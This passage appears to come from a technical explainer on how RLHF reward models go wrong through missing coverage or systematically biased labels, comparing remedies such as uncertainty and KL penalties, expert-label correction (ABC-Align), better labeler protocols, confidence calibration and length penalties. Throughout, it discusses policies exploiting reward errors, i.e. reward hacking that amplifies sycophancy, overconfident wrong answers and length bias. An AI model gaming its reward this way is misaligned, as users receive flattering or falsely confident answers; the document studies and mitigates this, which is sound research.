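Very rare labels are almost as much of a problem. Suppose 10 of 10,000 labeled pairs are of a kind that makes up half of the policy's outputs. Each of the 10 gets a weight of 500, so any random mistake among them counts 500 times. The dataset is then only about as informative as 40 equally weighted labels, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so a maximum weight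 of 10 can require a hundred times as many labels for the same guarantee.

Reweighting assumes the labelers' choices are right and changes only how much each one counts. In the derivation, the probability that labelers prefer one response to another appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels out. If labelers overrate confident answers and optimization has made such answers more common, the method gives more weight to the wrong labels on those answers. A reward model that had fitted those labels poorly may then learn the labelers' bias more closely.

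### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A more cautious approach leaves the reward model as it is but lowers the scores it is least sure of:

cautious score = learned reward − λ × uncertainty

Reinforcement learning researchers call this pessimism, and λ sets its strength. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies it to best-of-N selection, using the novelty detector described earlier to measure uncertainty. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the researchers picked one by the reward model's score, by familiarity alone, or by a combination of the two. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct with 512 candidates.

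| Test | Reward model only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3 percent accuracy, then lost almost 8 points as the number of candidates grew. The penalty prevented most of that loss. It worked much less well when the detector learned to predict a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's internal features, and accuracy with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9 percent.

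The researchers trained the detector only on answers to GSM8K questions, yet it also helped on the other two tests. There, familiarity alone did better than familiarity combined with the reward model's score. But familiarity is a good guide only when the language model's usual answers are good. One example suggests that the detector responds partly to format. The reward model's top answer out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

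Developers can also measure uncertainty by how much several reward models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining such models are special cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −τ ln E[e^(−r/τ)]

E is the average over the rewards r that the different models give a response. By default, τ is the same as in the drift penalty, so weakening the drift penalty strengthens the penalty for uncertainty.

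Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The plain average is 1.2. The formula gives 1.06 when τ is 10, −0.46 when τ is 1, and −1.84 when τ is 0.1. As τ falls, the result approaches the lowest score, which some developers use directly. Another common rule subtracts the variance divided by 2τ from the average. This matches the formula exactly if the rewards follow a normal distribution, but here it gives −11.6 when τ is 0.1, far below the lowest score. Variance estimates are also unreliable when there are few models. With five models, Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at 71 percent.

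These remedies depend on a good estimate of uncertainty, and no single method consistently gives the best one. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian method that estimates uncertainty in the final layer. Each was trained on three preference datasets and tested on how often its confident predictions were right. The Bayesian method scored highest in most settings but scored below an ensemble on one dataset.

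The choice of starting model mattered more. Methods that kept the underlying language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found that existing methods performed inconsistently across three preference datasets, although they generally beat choosing predictions at random. *RewardUQ* did not train policies with these estimates, so its ranking doesn't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

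The Bayesian method makes it easy to see why an uncertainty penalty misses systematic label error. In the version that *RewardUQ* tested, the uncertainty of a response with features z is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z)

where H is a constant plus a sum over the labeled pairs. Each pair adds the difference between its two responses' features, multiplied by itself. The multiplication removes the sign, so it makes no difference which response won. We could reverse every label in the dataset and the uncertainty would stay the same.

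If one feature differs by 1 in each of n labeled pairs and the constant is 1, the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n). This is 1 for a feature that never differed in the labeled data and 0.01 for one that differed in 10,000 pairs. In our earlier example, 10,000 biased labels made the log-odds wrong by 2.60, but with λ = 1 the penalty would subtract only 0.01. Disagreement within an ensemble has a similar problem, because models trained on the same biased labels tend to learn the same bias.

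The penalty can even favor an answer that labelers overrate. Suppose a wrong, confident answer of a familiar kind scores 0.41 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and a correct answer in an unusual style scores 1 with an uncertainty of 1. The correct answer ranks first without the penalty, but a λ of 1 lowers its score to 0 and the wrong answer's score only to 0.40.

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which inputs to label next. This fills gaps in coverage efficiently, but it directs new labels away from familiar inputs, including those whose existing labels are wrong.

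### Penalizing drift from the starting model

Standard RLHF already includes a safeguard, the KL penalty on moving away from the starting model. It requires no estimate of where the reward model is wrong. Raising its strength, τ, reduces the effect of every difference in learned reward, whether the difference comes from missing coverage, biased labels or real quality.

We can compare the effect on two earlier examples. In the first, the assistant initially gives the confident wrong answer half the time, and biased labels favor that answer by 0.41. In the second, the assistant initially gives an unlabeled response 0.1 percent of the time, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points.

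| Strength of the penalty (τ) | Wrong answer favored by biased labels | Overrated response that nobody labeled |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 50% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 88% | nearly 100% |

A strong penalty limits the harm in both cases but corrects neither reward. At best, it returns the assistant to its original behavior, which is much worse in the first case because the wrong answer was already common.

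The KL penalty works better against errors from missing coverage than against errors from wrong labels, because outputs missing from the labeled data are often ones the starting model rarely produces. Raising a response's share from 0.1 to 60 percent produces a KL divergence of about 3.5, whereas raising it from 50 to 60 percent produces 0.02. A policy can therefore exploit a reward bias on common answers while staying close to the starting model.

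A stronger penalty also limits real improvement. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the penalty's strength in standard RLHF, one somewhat weaker than their default produced better summaries. No setting did as well as their full method, which let the policy move further in stages.

Measuring drift from the latest policy helped in one set of experiments, but Wolf and colleagues got poor results when they continued training from each round's policy and measured drift from that policy. The two setups differ in many ways, so we can't be sure why the results differed. One likely reason is that Wolf and colleagues' policy had already overoptimized, and penalizing drift from a bad policy helps keep later policies bad. Developers should therefore check a new reference policy against labels they trust before measuring drift from it.

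### Which remedy helps with which error

| Remedy | Missing coverage | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| New labels on the policy's outputs | Corrects it until the policy moves on | Adds more wrong labels if labelers misjudge these outputs |
| Designed pairs | Supplies missing combinations of features | Helps to measure the bias but doesn't remove it |
| Reweighting old labels | Helps if relevant labels are scarce, but not if there are none | Keeps the error and may give it more weight |
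| Uncertainty penalty | Steers the policy away from unfamiliar outputs without correcting their scores | Leaves the error in place where labels are plentiful |
| Drift penalty | Limits the harm, especially from rare outputs | Limits the harm, but only weakly if the wrong answers were already common |

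## Remedies for wrong labels

The remedies for missing coverage all assume the labels are correct. To correct a systematic label error, developers need information that the ordinary labels don't contain. They can buy some expert labels, change the conditions under which labelers work, or edit the reward directly when they already know that a feature such as tone shouldn't affect it.

### Correcting many ordinary labels with a few expert ones

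Suppose ordinary labelers judge 10,000 pairs, each with a correct, hedged answer and a wrong, confident one, and choose the correct answer in 40 percent of them. Experts then judge a random 400 of these pairs and choose the correct answer in 90 percent. The ordinary labelers chose it in 41 percent of the same 400 pairs, which is 49 points too low. Adding 49 points to the 40 percent for all pairs gives a corrected estimate of 89 percent.

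Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. To train a reward model this way, developers apply the correction to the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimizes:

corrected loss = E_small + λ × (O_large − O_small)

E_small is the average loss on the expert labels. O_large is the average loss on the ordinary labels for the whole dataset, and O_small is the same average for only the pairs that experts also judged. With λ at 1, the formula gives the calculation above, 90 + (40 − 41) = 89. If the experts' pairs are a random sample of the whole dataset, O_large and O_small are equal on average, so the term in brackets adds no bias, however wrong the ordinary labels are.

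The ordinary labels help only by reducing noise, and *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this help is limited. Let ρ be the correlation between the effects of the two kinds of label on training. However many ordinary labels developers add, the variance of the corrected estimate can't fall below 1 − ρ² times the variance with expert labels alone. If ρ is 0.7, roughly what we would expect if the labels disagree on 15 percent of pairs, adding ordinary labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels. If ρ is 0.3, it helps at most as much as adding about 10 percent more expert labels. If the correlation is low and λ stays at 1, the corrected estimate can be noisier than one from the expert labels alone.

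ABC-Align gets past this limit by leaving some of the bias in. Training adjusts the reward model in many small steps, each following a gradient, the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The method mixes three gradients:

step = a × expert (small set) + b × ordinary (large set) + (1 − a − b) × ordinary (small set)

The share of the ordinary labels' bias that remains is 1 − a. Setting a to 1 gives the unbiased correction, and setting a to 0 and b to 1 ignores the experts. With very many ordinary labels, the average squared error of a step is smallest when

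a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias in the ordinary gradient, n is the number of expert labels in the step, and S is the noise per expert label that the ordinary labels can't remove. The method estimates what it needs to set a and b during training. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the best a is 0.33 with 50 expert labels, 0.83 with 500 and 0.98 with 5,000. With only 50 expert labels, the method therefore leaves two thirds of the bias in place.

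That trade-off makes sense if all errors of the same size do the same harm. But optimization can largely overcome random label noise, while it amplifies consistent errors, as the earlier example with two answers showed. Developers who plan to optimize hard against the reward therefore have a reason to set *a* closer to 1 than this formula gives.

In their main test, Frankel and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the original labels for a small part of the dataset as expert labels and randomly reversed some of the rest. With 1 percent expert labels and 20 percent of the others reversed, ABC-Align predicted 77 percent of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 70 percent for an unbiased correction and 64 percent for the expert labels alone. Because the reversals were random, this didn't test systematic label error.

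In a smaller, more relevant test, the ordinary labels came from other reward models, which disagreed with the original labels mostly on style, such as length and formatting. Expert labels made up 5 percent of the data.

| Source of the ordinary labels | Agreement with original labels | Expert labels only | Both kinds pooled | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
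| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling the labels without a correction did worse than ignoring the ordinary ones once agreement fell to 66 percent. ABC-Align did best in every row, including the last, where the ordinary labels agreed with the original ones half the time and so contained no useful information about preferences on average. Adding them still raised accuracy by 5 points. The extra labels may have kept the reward model from overfitting its few thousand expert labels. Part of the gain in the other rows could have the same cause, so it is hard to say why ABC-Align did best.

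The method also helped in policy training. When 5 percent of the labels came from experts and a tenth of the rest were reversed, direct preference optimization with the method reached 72 percent accuracy on held-out preferences, compared with 64 percent with expert labels alone. On grade-school math problems, the method scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than the unbiased correction.

### The correction needs overlap too

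All of this assumes that the inputs the experts judge come from the same distribution as the rest of the data. Suppose half the ordinary labels are on short answers, where labelers give a confident tone an undeserved bonus of 1 point, and half are on long reports, where the bonus is 2 points. If experts judge only short answers, they will find a bonus of 1 point. Subtracting 1 point from every confident response corrects the short answers but leaves the reports 1 point too high, for an average error of 0.5.

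Drawing the experts' inputs at random from the bulk data avoids this error on average. But if reports make up 1 percent of the data, 400 expert labels will include only about four reports. Developers can have experts judge more reports and then weight the results to match the bulk data. If a kind of output appears in neither set, the correction provides no evidence about it.

In the math experiment, a program checked some of the policy's current answers at every training step, so the correction could stay current as the policy changed. Human experts would have to keep labeling answers throughout training to do the same.

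### Changing how labelers work

Developers can also try to make the ordinary labels better. This changes the label-implied reward itself.

The clearest measured effect comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. They then added each set to the same starting data, trained a reward model on each combination, and compared the models' average scores on several benchmarks.

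| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task, the desired qualities and a guideline for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also a strict protocol with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Under the strict protocol, annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves. The researchers had checked beforehand that the three sets were similar, and reward models trained on them scored within 0.6 points of each other. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is larger than that spread, but the 0.4-point gain from labeling without help is too small to interpret. The experiment doesn't show which part of the protocol mattered, and it measured benchmark scores instead of how often annotators were wrong.

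The finished reward models were also much less affected by style than an earlier one. On test pairs where the worse response had the more appealing style, accuracy rose from 49.3 percent for the previous 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Llama to 86.5 percent for the new one. The new model also had far more training data, most of it filtered by AI judges and reward models, so better human labeling explains only part of the gain. The Skywork models that penalized correct, hedged answers in Fein and colleagues' tests appear to belong to this new series, so careful labeling can improve a reward model on most measures and still leave a large error on one feature.

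AI assistance can introduce new label errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. Those who viewed AI less favorably corrected more of its mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also wrongly changed more of its correct labels. More than half of the annotators did not answer the survey about their attitudes, so the link is only suggestive. Still, if many labelers accept the same mistaken suggestion, the resulting label error is systematic.

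Developers could measure such effects with a test like the one in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which has trusted labels for 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. An AI assistant splits each sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence and rates the claims. The raters are people recruited online without regard to their fact-checking skill. Developers could check ratings made with and without the assistant against the trusted labels to see whether it makes raters more accurate. They could then examine the remaining mistakes to see whether raters have started to copy the assistant's errors.

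Another proposal is to have people judge answers to other people's prompts, which would reduce sycophancy if the untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues is right. Suppose that 30 percent of labelers hold some false belief and choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 70 percent of the time, while everyone else chooses the agreeing answer 20 percent of the time. If the people who express the belief in their prompts also judge the answers, the agreeing answer wins 70 percent of comparisons. If randomly drawn labelers judge them instead, it wins 35 percent, and the reward implied by the labels is higher for the correcting answer.

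These numbers are invented. Independent labelers would help less if people prefer agreeable answers because such answers seem kinder, whatever their own beliefs. Independent labelers may also misread what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Giving labelers more time, training them or showing them a model-written critique may also help, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of any of these changes.

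Better conditions for labelers can also help with inputs the labels don't cover, such as long reports. Correcting the labels on short answers may reduce a bias that the reward model carries over to reports. To fix errors specific to reports, developers need labels on reports. Tools probably matter more for that labeling, because few people can check twenty pages of claims unaided.

### Calibrating stated confidence

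The reward can be edited without collecting new judgments. One early approach dealt with confidence that a model states as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that language models gave high confidence scores more often after training with RLHF or direct preference optimization than before it. The reward models they tested gave higher rewards to answers with a high confidence score attached, even when the answers were otherwise identical.

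PPO-M is one of two proposed corrections for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers attach random high and low confidence scores to the responses in existing preference data, then fine-tune the reward model to prefer high confidence on the responses that labelers chose and low confidence on those they rejected.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

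adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer with an r of 1.5 gets a final reward of 1.9 if the model states 90 percent confidence and 1.2 if it states 20 percent. An answer with an r of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90 percent confidence and 0.8 at 20 percent.

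Both methods brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy on six datasets. Compared with standard PPO, for example, PPO-M reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school math.

Neither PPO-M nor PPO-C uses expert labels, so each replaces a general bonus for confidence with one that depends on the labelers' judgment. If labelers chose a wrong answer because it sounded convincing, PPO-M teaches the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on that answer. PPO-C similarly favors high confidence when the reward model scores a wrong answer above average. On uncovered inputs, an arbitrary score would determine which answers should sound sure. Removing the uncertainty direction, as Fein and colleagues did, doesn't depend on labels in this way, but it can discard useful information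 about confidence.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

Shapira and colleagues derive how much developers would have to subtract from the reward to stop optimization from making sycophancy more common. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, the corrected reward is

r_corrected = r − λA

where A is 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest sufficient penalty is

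λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

Here β is the strength of optimization, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. This penalty produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

The same formula works for any yes-or-no feature. In our example with two answers, the learned reward favors the wrong, confident answer by 0.41, so m₁/m₀ is e^(0.41β) and the penalty is 0.41. The penalty equals the reward gap there at every strength of optimization, but with more varied responses it can differ from the average gap and change with β. Suppose half the agreeing responses score 1, half score −1, and all corrections score 0. The average gap is zero, but the penalty must be 0.43 when β is 1 and 0.86 when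 β is 5, because stronger optimization concentrates on the best-scoring agreeing responses.

The penalty prevents the behavior from getting worse, but it doesn't recover the true reward. In the two-answer example, the assistant would still give the wrong answer half the time, as it did before training. Faithful labels would have cut that rate to 10 percent at β = 1. Matching that result would take a penalty of 2.60, the full error in the log-odds. Developers can't learn that number without expert labels or another trusted standard.

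Applying the penalty also requires knowing which prompts express a false belief and which responses agree with it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a detector that reads the model's internal activations, and warn that a policy may exploit the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector misses one in ten of the wrong, confident answers, so the penalty of 0.41 applies only to the rest. At β = 5, the share of wrong answers then rises from 50 to 62 percent, compared with 88 percent without a penalty. But the answers the detector misses grow from 5 to 29 percent of the total.

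Missing coverage can undermine a remedy for wrong labels. A detector tested on two-sentence answers may miss agreement spread across a twenty-page report through the choice of evidence. If the detector does work on reports, the penalty can correct a carried-over bias there, even without preference labels on reports.

Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but did not test it in training. They cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one is an open question.

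### When removing one bias strengthens another

Changing the reward for one feature can also change how often other features appear, because features tend to occur together. Suppose a correct, hedged answer gets 0.5 more reward than a wrong, confident one, and the hedge makes it 20 tokens longer. Developers who want shorter answers subtract 4 points per 100 tokens. The hedged answer loses 0.8 more than the confident one, so its reward is now 0.3 lower. If the two answers start out equally likely and β = 1, the share of correct, hedged answers after training is 43 percent instead of 62.

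In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in actual training. They optimized the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts against the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model built on Llama. They trained with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting, each for 600 steps.

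| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26 points | 25 points | 30 points | 41 points |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But at the stronger setting, accuracy fell by 15 points on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The model's stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused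 the harm.

The experiment is weaker evidence for Lamparth and colleagues' explanation that optimization moved from length to confidence. Average confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the gap between them grew from 24 to 43 points mainly because the model got more answers wrong. A strong penalty might damage factual answers in some other way, for instance by discouraging the model from working through a question before it answers. The experiment didn't separately change how much the reward depended on confidence, which would have tested the explanation directly.

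The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the stronger setting runs from 29 to 52 percent, and the result at the weaker setting overlaps with that for no penalty. Tests with one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts can show that a length penalty sometimes does serious harm that ordinary checks miss, but not how common this is or whether larger models would react the same way. TriviaQA questions also differ from the training prompts, so the damage may have been greater there than on prompts like those used in training.

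A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. In the training experiment, however, the model's tendency to abandon an answer when a user objected did not change significantly.

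### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

Developers usually test an edited reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers cannot determine from any score computed on such a set whether the edit will succeed, even if the set includes the true reward of every response. When they change only the model that training starts from, and keep the test set, the true reward, the learned reward and the edit the same, the edit has four different outcomes.

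A simplified version of their construction shows why. Each answer is described by its length, confidence and correctness, with normally distributed values, and the true reward depends only on correctness. The learned reward gives an undeserved point per unit of length, which the developers then remove. At β = 1, removing it makes the optimized policy's average on each feature fall by that feature's covariance with length in the starting model's answers, or rise if the covariance is negative.

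| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident and more often correct. Rewarding length therefore happened to encourage lower confidence and correctness too, and removing that reward removes this effect. The responses in the test set come from elsewhere, so their scores are identical in all four rows. An audit on other inputs therefore can't show that a bias is gone from the current policy's outputs.

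Rankings also don't reveal changes in the scale of the rewards. If an edit halves every reward, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, but optimization has only half the effect. With faithful labels, the halving would raise the wrong answer's share at β = 1 from 10 percent to 25 percent.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policies trained before and after the edit, provided they measure the change in true reward and in every other unwanted feature. This is nearly true by definition, since those changes define the outcomes. The proof also assumes that developers can measure the true reward and have a complete list of unwanted features. In practice, a good result means that the edit didn't strengthen any of the unwanted features they measured.

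The problem also affects published methods. One method adjusts rewards to remove their correlation with length. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average strength of that correlation on a set of chat prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure combines answers to different prompts, while best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt. Within a single prompt, four of the five reward models favored shorter answers after the adjustment, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their original dependence on length. With one reward model, best-of-N accuracy on grade-school math fell by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues' method, which removes directions from the hidden state, did better and improved results for four of the five reward models.

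Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the new tests. Twelve others reported that the trained policy improved but did not report the effect on a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None measured confidence in the trained policy's outputs. The published results therefore can't rule out side effects for most of these methods, though they don't show that most of them fail.

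### Checks before relying on an edited reward

Lamparth and colleagues recommend several checks for anyone who edits a reward:

- Use the edited reward in best-of-N selection or a short training run, and compare the results with those from the original reward.
- Measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs, including the features that the edit didn't target.
- Report how widely the rewards vary before and after the edit, which reveals a change of scale.
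- Repeat the comparison with at least two starting models from different families.
- If the true reward falls, try weaker versions of the edit. If one of them helps, the original edit was too strong. If none does, the edit probably removed something useful.

Whoever judges correctness should not share the biases of the reward being tested, so our assistant's developers need experts to label outputs from both policies. With 400 answers from each policy, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points. That is small enough to detect a 15-point fall like the one on TriviaQA, but detecting a 3-point fall would take more than 2,000 answers from each policy. The developers also have to include long reports, because a tone penalty that works on short answers may remove useful warnings from a report whose evidence is uncertain.
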